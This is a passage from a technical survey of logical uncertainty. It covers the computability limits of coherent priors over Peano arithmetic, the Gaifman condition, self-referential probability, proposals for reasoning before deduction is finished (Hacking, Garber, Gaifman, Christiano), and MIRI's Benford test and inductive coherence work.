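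P(A ∧ ∀x φ(x)) = lim P(A ∧ φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ))

and dividing both sides by P(A) gives the condition for the conditional probabilities.

A proves or refutes every equation between particular numbers. For example, it proves 2 × 3 = 6 and refutes 2 × 3 = 7. It also proves that every compound name such as "2 × 3" refers to one of 0, 1, 2 and so on. P(φ | A) is therefore correct for every sentence without quantifiers. The induction over quantifiers then works as before, without needing PA's principle of induction. So P(φ | A) is 1 if φ is true in the standard model and 0 otherwise.

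If a program's guesses converged to P, we could use them to guess whether any sentence φ of arithmetic is true. At each stage, we answer "true" if the current guess at P(A ∧ φ) is above 0.0005, and "false" otherwise. If φ is true, then P(A ∧ φ) = P(A) = 0.001, so the answers settle on "true". If φ is false, then P(A ∧ φ) = 0, so they settle on "false". This procedure would eventually be right about whether any given program halts on every input, and no computable procedure can do that. So P is not limit-computable, and by Tarski's theorem it is not arithmetically definable either.

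Both constructions have the same difficulty, because they depend on knowing which sentences have a nameable model. Any nameable model of A makes exactly the same sentences of arithmetic true as the standard model does, so for any sentence φ of arithmetic, "A and φ" has a nameable model exactly when φ is true. Anyone who knew which sentences have a nameable model could therefore tell which sentences of arithmetic are true.

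Hutter and colleagues called approximating their agent's operations an open problem, and one of them wrote in 2015 that the remaining work was computational. No program can approach the prior on every sentence of a language that includes addition and multiplication, even if the program never has to report how close it is. An approximation could still succeed on a limited class of sentences, or in a language too weak to state A. Hintikka's treatment of ravens avoids the problem because its language has only a few one-place predicates, which cannot express arithmetic.

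The proof requires only that a coherent prior satisfy the Gaifman condition and give A a positive probability. The prior can be dogmatic about everything else. A reasoner could avoid the conflict by giving A probability 0, but could then never come to accept the rules of addition and multiplication by conditioning.

### Coherence over PA alone

Dropping the Gaifman condition makes limit-computable priors possible. Mercier and colleagues start from the single complete theory built from a list of sentences, and credit Solomon Feferman with observing in 1960 that arithmetic can define such a theory. Every sentence then has probability 0 or 1, so conditioning never changes the probabilities.

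To allow for learning, they start the same construction from different observations and average the results. For example, one starting theory could be PA plus "raven 1 is black", and another PA plus "raven 1 is not black", with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The average is coherent over PA and limit-computable, and gives "raven 1 is black" probability 0.7. Someone who sees that raven 1 is black drops the second theory.

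But after that observation only one theory remains, so every probability is 0 or 1 and the reasoner can learn nothing more. With m theories, conditioning can change the probabilities at most m − 1 times, because each change removes at least one theory. The construction proves that limit-computable priors can allow some learning, but Demski's prior, which spreads its weight over infinitely many theories, is a much better example.

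Mercier and colleagues also prove that nothing more accessible than limit-computability is possible. A short diagonal argument already shows that no coherent prior over PA is computable. Their proof takes a different route and gives more information. Suppose P is coherent over PA and computable, and let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a list of all sentences:

1. Compute P(φ₁) and P(¬φ₁) with increasing accuracy until one of them is certain to be above 0. They add up to 1, so this must happen. Keep that sentence.
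2. Compute the probability of the kept sentence together with φ₂, and together with ¬φ₂. These add up to the positive probability of the kept sentence, so at least one of them is positive. Wait until one is certain to be positive, and keep that choice too.
3. Continue in this way through the list.

The program only has to find one positive probability at each fork. It never has to establish that a probability is 0, which might take forever. PA cannot refute any of the resulting conjunctions, since each has positive probability. A contradiction would use only finitely many of the kept sentences, so the whole set is consistent with PA. The set also contains either each sentence or its negation, so the program would decide a complete consistent extension of PA.

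Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out, because it applies to every consistent extension of PA whose sentences a program can list.

Approximating P from one side is as hard as computing it. Suppose a program could produce rising lower bounds that converge to each probability, as programs can for Solomonoff's prior. A lower bound of 0.37 for P(¬φ) means that P(φ) is at most 0.63. If the lower bound for P(φ) has reached 0.62, we know P(φ) to within 0.01. The upper and lower bounds on P(φ) would eventually come as close together as we liked, so P would be computable. The same holds for falling upper bounds.

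A computable prior must therefore give up certainty about some theorems of PA, or additivity for some sentences that PA proves incompatible. Mercier and colleagues suggest weakening the requirement to something like P(B | A and A → B) = 1 for any sentences A and B. A reasoner who learned both A and A → B would then be certain of B without having to know in advance everything that follows from the axioms.

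### True Π1 sentences and coherent priors

The path argument also applies to the assumptions of Sawin and Demski. If P gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1, a path of positive probability can never reject one. A limit-computable P of this kind would lead to a limit-computable complete theory that contains PA and all the true Π1 sentences. A direct argument shows that no such P exists.

Let P be coherent over PA, with guesses that converge to P(φ) for every sentence φ. For a sentence G, call a stage settled if every later guess at G differs from the guess at that stage by at most 1/8. Settled stages exist because the guesses converge. Gödel's method lets us choose G so that PA proves it equivalent to "at the first settled stage, the guess at G is at most 1/2".

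Let N be the first settled stage, and let R be the sentence "stage N is settled". R is a true Π1 sentence, because it states that every later guess passes a mechanical check. For each stage before N, some later guess shows that it is not settled, and PA can prove this by following the program up to that guess. If we add R as an assumption, PA can therefore prove that N is the first settled stage. It can also compute the guess at stage N, and so it settles G. There are two cases:

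- If the guess at stage N is at most 1/2, PA proves that R implies G, so P(R) ≤ P(G). No later guess is above 5/8, so P(G) ≤ 5/8.
- If the guess at stage N is above 1/2, PA proves that R implies ¬G, so P(R) ≤ 1 − P(G). No later guess is below 3/8, so P(R) ≤ 5/8.

In both cases, P gives a true Π1 sentence a probability of at most 5/8.

We can lower the bound by using more alternatives. Take sentences G₁, …, G₁₀₀₀, where Gᵢ states that Gᵢ has the lowest guess at the first stage where the guesses at all thousand have settled, with ties going to the smallest i. Only one of them can be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. PA, together with the true Π1 sentence that the guesses have settled, proves the one with the lowest guess. By making the allowed movement small enough, we can bring the probability of that Π1 sentence below 1/1000 or as close above it as we like. The same argument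 works for any number of alternatives, so every coherent limit-computable prior over PA gives some true Π1 sentences arbitrarily low probabilities.

This applies to Demski's prior, which gives every consistent sentence a positive probability but gives some true Π1 sentences a probability below one in a million. In the proof, each of these sentences asserts that the prior's own approximation has settled. A reasoner who accepts one of them can condition on it, but the updated prior is still coherent and limit-computable, so there is another true Π1 sentence to which it gives a very low probability.

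Sawin and Demski's abstract doesn't list the coherence properties their theorem assumes. If these included full coherence of the limiting probabilities over PA, no prior would satisfy the assumptions, and the theorem would be vacuously true. Under at least two weaker readings, the theorem is not vacuous.

One reading requires only what the proof about S uses. An assignment that gives 1 to every true sentence written in Π1 form and 0 to every other sentence satisfies it. A program can approach this assignment by treating each Π1 sentence as true until it finds a counterexample. If PA proves that a true Π1 sentence excludes φ, then φ is false, so φ has probability 0 as required. But the assignment also gives 0 to both the twin prime conjecture and its negation. The obvious repair is to require P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1, but that alone makes the assumptions impossible to satisfy. The argument about G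 requires only that P(φ) = 1 whenever PA proves that a sentence with probability 1 implies φ. This now holds because such a sentence excludes ¬φ, so P(¬φ) = 0 and therefore P(φ) = 1.

On the other reading, the guesses become more and more coherent but need not converge. A program can then come close to certainty about every true Π1 sentence. At each stage, it looks for a way of assigning "true" and "false" to as many sentences from the start of a list as it can, with these restrictions:

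- Every Π1 sentence that has survived checking so far is true.
- The theorem prover has not yet found a contradiction between the assignment and PA.

The program considers at most the first n sentences at stage n. For any fixed portion of the list, it eventually finds counterexamples to all the false Π1 sentences and detects every assignment that contradicts PA. From then on, its answers for that portion respect the rules of coherence and include all the true Π1 sentences. Its answers for other sentences may keep changing. The argument about S applies to such a program without assuming that its answers converge, and shows that its guesses for a certain true Π2 sentence return to near 0 again and again.

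A coherent prior can assign probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence if it only needs to be definable in arithmetic. We can build such a prior by applying the construction from a list of sentences to a starting set that contains PA and all the true Π1 sentences. A formula of arithmetic can define this set, and the theory built from it, because truth restricted to Π1 sentences is definable.

### Probabilities about the prior itself

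Another requirement is that a reasoner should be right about their own probabilities. Suppose the language has a symbol for P. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, points out that inconsistency follows from the principle that if P(φ) = x, then P gives probability 1 to "P(φ) = x". Her example is a sentence π that states that its own probability is not greater than 1/2. If P(π) is 1/2 or less, the reasoner is certain of its exact value, which implies π, so P(π) should be 1. If P(π) is greater than 1/2, the reasoner is certain of a value that implies ¬π, so P(π) should be 0.

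In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a weaker principle. If P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then P should give probability 1 to "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". The value P(π) = 1/2 is now acceptable. The reasoner is certain that P(π) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower interval around 1/2, but is not certain whether it is above 1/2. They used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some coherent P satisfies the principle for every sentence, including those that mention P.

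A limit-computable P can do this too. Any violation of coherence or of the principle shows up in finitely many sufficiently accurate values, so a program can choose the values digit by digit, in a set order, always taking the lowest digit that no violation has yet ruled out. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, a reader objected that nobody had shown that P is definable in its own language. The digit-by-digit method gives a formula of arithmetic that defines P, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoner believes the symbol for P means what the formula defines.

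The weaker principle conflicts with the Gaifman condition. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "P(λ) is below 1". If P(λ) were below 1, say 0.9, the reasoner would be certain that P(λ) is below 0.95. This implies λ, so P(λ) would have to be 1. Hence P(λ) = 1, and for every n the reasoner is certain that P(λ) is above 1 − 1/n. By the Gaifman condition, the reasoner is then certain that this holds for all n together, so it is certain that P(λ) is not below 1. This is the negation of λ, so P(λ) would have to be 0, contradicting P(λ) = 1. Without the Gaifman condition, the reasoner can be certain that P(λ) is below 1 and, for each particular n, certain that it is above 1 − 1/n. In any model of these statements, P(λ) is below 1 by an amount smaller than any ordinary positive fraction.

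### Which requirements can be combined

The table lists the combinations for a language that includes arithmetic, assuming the axioms of PA are true. A prior is "strongly non-dogmatic" if it gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, and "accurate about itself" if it satisfies Christiano and colleagues' principle.

| Requirements | Computable | Limit-computable | Arithmetically definable | Exists at all |
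|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent over PA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent over PA, strongly non-dogmatic | No | Yes, Demski's prior | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent over PA, accurate about itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent over PA, certain of every true Π1 sentence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent over PA, Gaifman condition | No | No | No | Yes, but only truth in the standard model |
| Coherent, Gaifman condition, non-dogmatic, PA not assumed | No | No | No | Yes, the prior of Hutter and colleagues |
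| Coherent over PA, Gaifman condition, strongly non-dogmatic | No | No | No | No |
| Coherent over PA, Gaifman condition, accurate about itself | No | No | No | No |

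## Probabilities before deduction is finished, 1967 to 2014

No program can compute a coherent prior over PA, so any probabilities that a reasoner can compute for all its sentences must be incoherent somewhere. The statistician L. J. Savage raised a practical version of this problem in the 1960s. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory of rational belief only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) responded by weakening the theory so that a reasoner's probabilities have to be consistent only with what the reasoner has worked out so far.

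### Consistency with what the reasoner has worked out

Let p be the smallest prime with more than 10^100 digits. PA proves what its last digit is, but nobody could carry out the calculation. Exactly one of the four claims "p ends in 1", "p ends in 3", "p ends in 7" and "p ends in 9" is true, because a prime this large cannot end in 5 or in an even digit. A beginner who has not thought about this may treat the claims as unrelated.

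Hacking counts a case as possible for a person until their experience or reasoning has ruled it out. For the beginner there are 16 possible cases, one for each way the four claims could be true or false. Suppose the beginner gives each claim probability 0.9 and buys a ticket on each for 90 cents, $3.60 in all. Each ticket pays $1 if its claim is true. As far as the beginner can tell, all four tickets could win, for a profit of 40 cents, so the bets are not sure to lose. Once the beginner notices that exactly one claim is true, they can see that the tickets will pay $1 in total, for a loss of $2.60. From then on, Hacking's rule requires the four probabilities to add up to 1.

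Richard Pettigrew developed this proposal in 2021 and showed that it also fits a defence of coherence based on accuracy instead of bets. Inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the claim's truth value, 1 or 0. If each of the four claims has probability 1/2, the total is 4 × 1/4 = 1 for all 16 combinations of truth values. If each has probability 1/4, the total is 9/16 + 3/16 = 3/4 whenever exactly one claim is true. Someone who knows that exactly one is true is therefore more accurate with 1/4, whichever claim it is. The beginner cannot rule out that all four are true, in which case 1/4 each would give a total of 4 × 9/16 = 2.25. So 1/2 is a defensible probability for each claim until the beginner notices how the claims are related.

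Pettigrew also asked how beliefs should change at that moment. If the beginner already had a probability for "exactly one of these claims is true", they can condition on that sentence. If they had never considered it, he requires only that some set of weights on the 16 cases gives the old probabilities, and gives the new ones after we delete the excluded cases and scale up the rest. With equal weights of 1/16, each claim's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

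Other weights also start from 1/2 and end somewhere else:

| Cases | Weight |
|---|---|
| Only "p ends in 1" is true | 0.07 |
| Only one of the other three claims is true | 0.01 for each |
| Only "p ends in 1" is false | 0.07 |
| Only one of the other three claims is false | 0.01 for each |
| All four are true | 0.4 |
| All four are false | 0.4 |

Each claim has probability 1/2 here too. But when the beginner deletes every case except those with exactly one true claim, "p ends in 1" rises to 0.07/0.1 = 0.7, and each of the others falls to 0.1. By changing the small weights we can reach any four probabilities that add up to 1, so the rule requires the beginner to change the probabilities but doesn't determine their new values.

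Pettigrew argues that even such a weak theory can require someone to be certain of a theorem. Any theorem could be one that somebody has failed to work out, but what it requires depends on the person. A logic teacher who has derived the same formula dozens of times has ruled out every case in which it is false, and would be irrational to remain unsure of it.

### Treating an implication as something to learn

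Hacking's proposal allows uncertainty about logic, and Daniel Garber argued in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that science needs it. In 1915 Einstein defended his theory of gravitation by pointing out that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Call the theory h and the anomaly e. Einstein was already certain of e, so P(e) = 1, and conditioning on e does not change the probability of h. The philosopher Clark Glymour had concluded that Bayesian reasoners can never count old evidence in favour of a new theory.

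Garber answers that Einstein learned in 1915 that h implies e. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as anyone stated h, but a real physicist has to discover it, and the discovery can raise the probability of h.

To represent this, Garber gives up the "scientific robot" with probabilities for every sentence of an ideal language. He compares his version of Bayesianism to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem. The scientist enters "h implies e" as a single unit with no internal structure, so it can have any probability even if it is a logical truth.

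One rule keeps the new sentence from being a mere label:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B")

This rule gives probability 0 to the case where A is true and implies B but B is false. Garber proves that the rule is compatible with giving every implication a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except implications from a tautology to a contradiction, which get 0.

He then shows that learning an implication can support a theory. In his example the reasoner is certain of e and spreads the probability as follows:

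| | h implies e | h does not imply e |
|---|---|---|
| **h true** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **h false** | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The theory starts at 0.4. When the reasoner learns that h implies e, it rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Garber considered a rival account, which he traced to the statistician I. J. Good, in which a reasoner who discovers an implication just revises their probabilities until they are coherent again. Suppose h has probability 0.5 and "h and e" has 0.3. After learning that h implies e, the reasoner must make the two equal, but could set both to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6. The account also fails for Mercury. If e is already certain, h and "h and e" already have the same probability, so discovering the implication requires no revision.

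Conditioning gives a definite answer where Good's account does not, but only because the table contains more numbers, which the theory does not determine. If we replace the top row with 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row with 0.3 and 0.3, then h and "h implies e" each have probability 0.4 as before, and the table satisfies Garber's rule. But learning the implication then lowers the probability of h to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Garber acknowledges in his notes that the probability of h may rise, fall or stay the same. It rises exactly when the reasoner thinks h is more likely to imply e if h is true than if h is false, and he found no illuminating way to say when a reasoner ought to think so.

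Richard Jeffrey offered a partial answer in the same year. Suppose that "h implies e" has probability 0.4 and "h implies not-e" has 0.2, and that the reasoner knows they are not both true. Suppose also that learning only that h settles the question of e would not make h less likely. Then h must keep at least its prior probability of 0.4 within those cases, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 of the total. None of it can be in the cases where h implies not-e, because e is certain. So when the reasoner learns that h implies e, the probability of h rises to at least 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. This guarantees support for the theory, but it requires one more assumption about what the reasoner believed beforehand.

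Garber's reasoner is also still better at logic than people, because it must be certain of every tautology its units can form. With 100 units, a truth table has 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. Glymour accepted that discovering a logical connection is what matters, but he thought the interesting work was in describing the connection, and that degrees of belief added little.

### Working with a small set of sentences

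Garber's units hide all of their structure. In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed a way to keep some of it. The reasoner works with a finite set of sentences and their combinations using "and", "or" and "not". A proof counts only if every line is in this collection. The reasoner must give probability 1 to any sentence with such a proof. If such a proof shows that two sentences are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities.

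If the stock contains only the four claims about p, each claim can have probability 1/2, because the proof that they exclude each other uses sentences about remainders on division by 10, which are not in the stock. If the reasoner adds those sentences, the proof can be carried out within the stock, and the probabilities have to change. Gaifman thus gives the vague phrase "what the reasoner has worked out" an exact meaning. The drawback is that a probability now depends on which other sentences the reasoner happens to be considering.

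Hacking, Garber and Gaifman all describe which assignments are acceptable. Paul Christiano wanted an algorithm that picks one. According to the abstract that MIRI published in June 2014, the main difficulty was to relax logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences or the ability to learn from evidence. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, a blog post about the report, describes the construction in four steps:

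1. Choose a finite set of sentences, together with their negations.
2. Impose consistency rules that a program can check quickly by looking at pairs of sentences. For example, φ and "not not φ" must have the same probability, and φ and ¬φ must add up to 1.
3. Give each sentence a starting weight, which is larger for shorter sentences.
4. Of all the assignments that obey the rules, choose the one closest to the starting weights.

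Closeness here means low cross-entropy. If μ(φ) is the starting weight of φ, the algorithm looks for the P that makes

−Σ μ(φ) log P(φ)

as small as possible. A sentence with a large weight adds a lot to this sum if its probability is low, so the algorithm tries hardest to keep the probabilities of short sentences up.

Suppose each claim about the last digit of p has the same weight w as its negation. A claim with probability x and its negation then contribute −w(log x + log(1 − x)), which is smallest at x = 1/2 whatever the value of w. So before the program has checked how the four claims are related, each has probability 1/2, regardless of its length.

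The four probabilities must also sum to 1. If all the claims have the same weight, the weighted sum is smallest when the four probabilities are equal, so each falls to 1/4. This agrees with number theory, since in the long run primes are spread evenly over the four endings.

The weights matter once several sentences compete. If "p ends in 1" had twice the weight of each of the others, perhaps because the digit 1 is easier to write in the formal language, it would get a probability of about 0.33 and the others about 0.22. The post raises doubts about this feature, including the question of what information shows that longer sentences are less likely to be true. According to the post, the weights are essential for proving that the method can learn from examples.

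Rules about pairs of claims can leave the probabilities of a larger set inconsistent, and whether the program detects this depends on which sentences it started with. If two claims exclude each other, their probabilities can add up to at most 1. Giving all four claims probability 1/2 satisfies all six such rules, although the four probabilities then add up to 2. The program can rule this out if the set also contains "p ends in 1 or 3" and "p ends in 7 or 9". The probability of each must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two parts, and the two must add up to 1 because exactly one of them is true, so the four original probabilities must also add up to 1.

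Christiano's report also discusses positive semidefinite methods, which detect the error without the extra sentences. They require that no weighted sum of truth values have a negative variance. Let N be the number of true claims among the four. With each at probability 1/2, the expected value of N is 2. No two claims can both be true, so N is always 0 or 1, and N² also has expected value 2. The variance would then be 2 − 2² = −2, which is impossible. In general, if the four probabilities sum to s, the variance is s − s², so s can be at most 1.

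*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* compares this with a method of its author's own, which proves some relations among the sentences and then spreads probability as evenly as those relations allow:

| What the reasoner has proved | Cases left | Probability of each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1/2 |
| No two claims are both true | 5 | 1/5 |
| Exactly one claim is true | 4 | 1/4 |

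The probability falls too far at first, because the reasoner still allows for a prime that ends in none of the four digits. Demski's process gives a similar result when it draws from a finite set and makes only short checks for contradictions. If those checks detect that the claims exclude each other, the process accepts whichever claim it draws first and rejects the others, so the chances of drawing each claim have the same role as Christiano's weights.

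### Possibilities sorted by quantifier depth

These methods need someone to choose the sentences. Huang (2019), in *On Learning to Prove*, avoided this choice by spreading probability over complete descriptions of the world at a given level of detail. That level is the quantifier depth, the largest number of nested "for all" and "there is" quantifiers. For example, "every object has a smaller one" has depth 2, because it means "for all x, there is a y smaller than x". The idea comes from Jaakko Hintikka, who had used simpler descriptions of this kind to give universal laws a positive probability.

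Suppose the language has a single relation, "x is less than y". At depth 1, an object either is or is not less than itself, so there are two kinds of object. A description states which kinds exist, so there are 2² = 4 descriptions, including the one with no objects.

At depth 2, a description also covers how each object is related to others. A second object y can be less than x or not, greater than x or not, and less than itself or not, which makes eight kinds of companion for x. A kind of object is now fixed by whether it is less than itself and by which of the eight kinds of companion it has, so there are 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds. A description again states which kinds exist:

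| Depth | Kinds of object | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 512 | 2^512, or about 10^154 |
| 3 | 2^(2^35 + 1) | 2 to the power of the number on the left |

The number of kinds of object at depth 3 has about ten billion digits, and the number of descriptions is 2 raised to the number of kinds. Huang calls this growth super-exponential and says that the proposal is a thought experiment unless someone modifies it. He suggests a partial remedy, which is to treat some combinations of properties as indistinguishable until the reasoner needs to tell them apart. This leaves fewer descriptions, but the prover can no longer find every proof.

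Many of the descriptions are contradictory in ways that are hard to detect. The system represents unfinished deduction by letting a reasoner give such a description a positive probability until it finds the contradiction. Two equivalent sentences can therefore have different probabilities. If C is a contradiction that the reasoner has not recognised, "φ or C" is equivalent to φ but also covers some impossible descriptions that φ does not, so it can have a higher probability. Huang wants this result, because a reasoner that had to give equivalent sentences equal probabilities would need a theorem prover before it could assign any.

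Huang requires only that a reasonable reasoner never give probability 0 to a description it has not refuted. Beyond that, he proposes learning the probabilities from experience. Two players take turns in a game about whether a description is consistent, and they improve by playing against themselves, as chess and Go programs have done. He did not build or test such a player.

### Beliefs before an implication is noticed

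Most of these rules hardly constrain a reasoner's beliefs until it notices a logical relation, and they can leave a lot open even then. A reasoner who knows that exactly one of the four claims about p is true can give 0.97 to "p ends in 1" and 0.01 to each of the others without breaking any rule of Hacking, Garber or Gaifman. Christiano's algorithm does select definite probabilities, but in this example they depend on the lengths of the sentences, which have nothing to do with the last digits of primes.

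Defenders of Hacking's approach answer the related charge that it excuses laziness with a theorem of Good's, published in the same year, which Hacking himself pointed to. According to the theorem, a reasoner should expect free information to improve their decisions, or at least not to harm them. Pettigrew uses it to say when somebody ought to think harder. If there is a $10 prize for naming a remote digit of π, a reasoner who gives each digit probability 1/10 expects to win $1 by guessing and $10 by computing, so they should compute if it costs them less than $9. If it costs more, they can rationally leave the digit unknown, which also answers Savage. A being that could reason at no cost ought to be logically omniscient.

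The reply works less well for a reasoner whose probabilities are bad. Someone who gives 0.99 to the digit 7, for no reason, expects to win $9.90 without computing anything. They value the computation at 10 cents, so the theorem gives them almost no reason to do it. Pettigrew's account allows the 0.99 itself as long as the reasoner has not ruled out that the digit is 7.

A subjective Bayesian may be content with this, since the theory also allows odd starting opinions about coins and ravens. In mathematics, though, a reasoner often has relevant evidence long before a proof. Of the 166 primes below 1,000 other than 2 and 5, 40 end in 1, 42 in 3, 46 in 7 and 38 in 9. Anyone who has counted them has a good reason to prefer 1/4 to 0.97 for the last digit of p, although the counts do not imply anything about p. A theory that requires this preference needs a rule about patterns across many sentences,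 in addition to rules about which sentences imply which.

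## From the Benford test to logical induction, 2015 to 2016

Primes below 1,000 end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so someone who has counted them has reason to give each ending a probability of about 1/4 for a much larger prime. In 2015 and 2016, Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI looked for rules that require this kind of inference, and for algorithms that satisfy them.

As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) note in *Logical Induction*, a program can converge to a coherent assignment, and so eventually be right about every theorem, even if it gives each one probability 0 until it finds a proof. In their paper on inductive coherence, Garrabrant and colleagues reject the remedy of requiring the program to be certain, at stage n, of every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols, because this still allows any probability for theorems with longer proofs.

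### The Benford test

Under Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring collections of numbers, a number begins with the digit d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. For example, six of the first twenty begin with 1, starting with 3⁹ = 19,683 and 3¹¹ = 177,147. 3ᵏ begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2, and in the long run these fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

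Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, applied the law to powers of 3 that are too large to compute. They used a sequence written 3↑ⁿ3, which begins as follows:

| n | 3↑ⁿ3 | First digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3³ = 27 | 2 |
| 2 | 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987 | 7 |
| 3 | 3^3^...^3, a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes | Unknown |

They doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third number. But because the number is a power of 3, they consider log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, the only reasonable probability that the digit is 1.

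The Benford test applies to a program that assigns a probability to each sentence within a time limit that depends on the sentence's position in a fixed list. The program passes if its probabilities for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" tend to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. Even if the time limit is generous, the numbers eventually become so large that the program presumably can't compute their digits in time. The test requires convergence along a sequence of different sentences, whereas earlier convergence results followed a single sentence as computing time increased.

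A program could pass by having the number 0.301 written into it, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a generalised test. Frequency alone is not enough for this. Suppose half the claims in a list are true, and they are exactly the even-numbered ones. Anyone who notices this should give each claim 0 or 1 instead of 1/2. The generalised test therefore covers only irreducible patterns, which are sequences of provable or refutable sentences with no shortcut of this kind. Let W be any program that quickly picks out some of the sentences, let K(W) be its length in bits, and let r be the proportion of provable sentences among the first m that it picks. The sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability p if, for some constant c and all W and m ≥ 3,

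|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m

Without the factor c × K(W), this bound allows a deviation of about 0.015 after 10,000 sentences and 0.0016 after a million. It comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the average of independent coin tosses strays from its expected value. If coin tosses determined which sentences were provable, the sequence would almost surely be an irreducible pattern.

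A program passes the generalised test if its probabilities tend to p on every irreducible pattern. For this to imply the original test, the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 must follow Benford's law and their first digits must contain no quickly detectable pattern. Both assumptions are plausible, but nobody has proved them.

### An algorithm that passes

The algorithm chooses a probability for sentence number N by looking for a good reference class, meaning a set of similar sentences whose truth values it can check:

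1. It considers the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.
2. It treats each short program X that accepts N as a possible reference class, consisting of all the sentences that X accepts.
3. It treats each short program Y that accepts N as a possible objection, which claims that the sentences Y accepts are special.
4. For each pair X and Y, it goes through the sentences that both accept, stopping at the first one that a theorem prover cannot settle in time. It records the number Q of settled sentences and the proportion F that were provable.
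5. It gives each candidate P a score for that pair, equal to the larger of K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)).
6. For each objection, it uses the reference class with the lowest score. It then outputs the candidate whose worst score over all objections is lowest.

Suppose F is 0.301 and the candidate is 0.4. The second part of the score is about 6.6/K(Y) after 10,000 settled sentences and 61/K(Y) after a million, so a wrong candidate's score keeps growing. The proof that the algorithm passes the generalised test (Theorem 3 of the paper) uses this fact twice. If the reference class is the irreducible pattern, a candidate very close to p scores below some fixed bound against every objection. If the objection is the pattern, any candidate more than a small distance from p eventually scores above that bound. The output must therefore tend to p.

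If T(N) is the time allowed for running each of the other programs, the algorithm takes time of order T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N). For the millionth sentence, N⁴ alone is 10²⁴. Garrabrant and colleagues say this running time is impractical. The theorem also guarantees nothing about any particular sentence. In the Benford sequence, the only settled cases are 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, neither of which begins with 1. A person arrives at 0.301 by using the much larger class of powers of 3.

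The algorithm also makes no attempt to satisfy the rules of probability, even in the limit, which the paper calls its main drawback.

### Uniform and inductive coherence

In August 2015 a post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proposed a condition called uniform coherence, which requires a program to respect provable relations between sentences early. The 2016 paper on inductive coherence gives a revised version. Let Mₙ(φ) be a program's probability for φ at stage n. Call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can print the nth one in time polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ steps. The sentences must be quick to write down, but their proofs can be as long as we like. The program is inductively coherent if:

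1. Its probability for a contradiction tends to 0.
2. Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and each φₙ provably implies the next.
3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for each n, PA proves that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

If every φₙ is a theorem, applying the third condition to φₙ and two contradictions shows that Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 (Theorem 2). A similar argument extends the third condition to any fixed number of alternatives (Theorem 3). For example, once n is large, the probabilities at stage n of the nine claims about the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 must add up to nearly 1, even though the program is still far from computing the digit. Because a sequence may also repeat the same sentence forever, the conditions imply that the program's probabilities for every sentence converge and that the limit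 is coherent (Theorem 5).

A reader of the 2015 post thought that the theorem of Sawin and Demski applied to uniform coherence. The post had considered the sentences "PA is consistent for proofs up to a certain length" for increasing lengths. Each is a theorem if PA is consistent, so their probabilities must tend to 1. The reader concluded that a uniformly coherent program must become certain of every true Π1 sentence and therefore disbelieve some true Π2 sentences.

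The reply was that the instances become nearly certain but the general claim need not. The probability of "PA has no short contradiction" can tend to 1 as the length limit for "short" increases, while the probability of "PA is consistent" stays at 0.6. The reader agreed and called the objection a "silly mistake". The limit of a uniformly coherent program is a coherent, limit-computable prior, and every such prior over PA gives some true Π1 sentences very low probabilities. Uniform coherence also constrains timing. A program that merely converges to a coherent limit must eventually give each instance a probability near 1, but its probability for the nth instance at stage n could remain low for every n.

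Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductively coherent program exists (Theorem 6). It uses a variant of Demski's process that draws random programs and accepts or rejects each program's output as a whole. At stage n, it draws 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and checks for contradictions using proofs of length up to 2ⁿ. It also rejects a set of sentences if it can find a contradiction both when it adds some further sentence and when it adds that sentence's negation instead.

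The process can make early predictions because it draws whole programs. A short program that prints an endless sequence of theorems is almost certain to appear among the first few thousand or few million draws, depending on its length. Only finitely many earlier draws could conflict with it, and once n is large enough, the process detects their contradictions and rejects them. From then on, accepting the program means accepting the nth theorem by stage n, however long its proof.

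### Why the two properties were hard to combine

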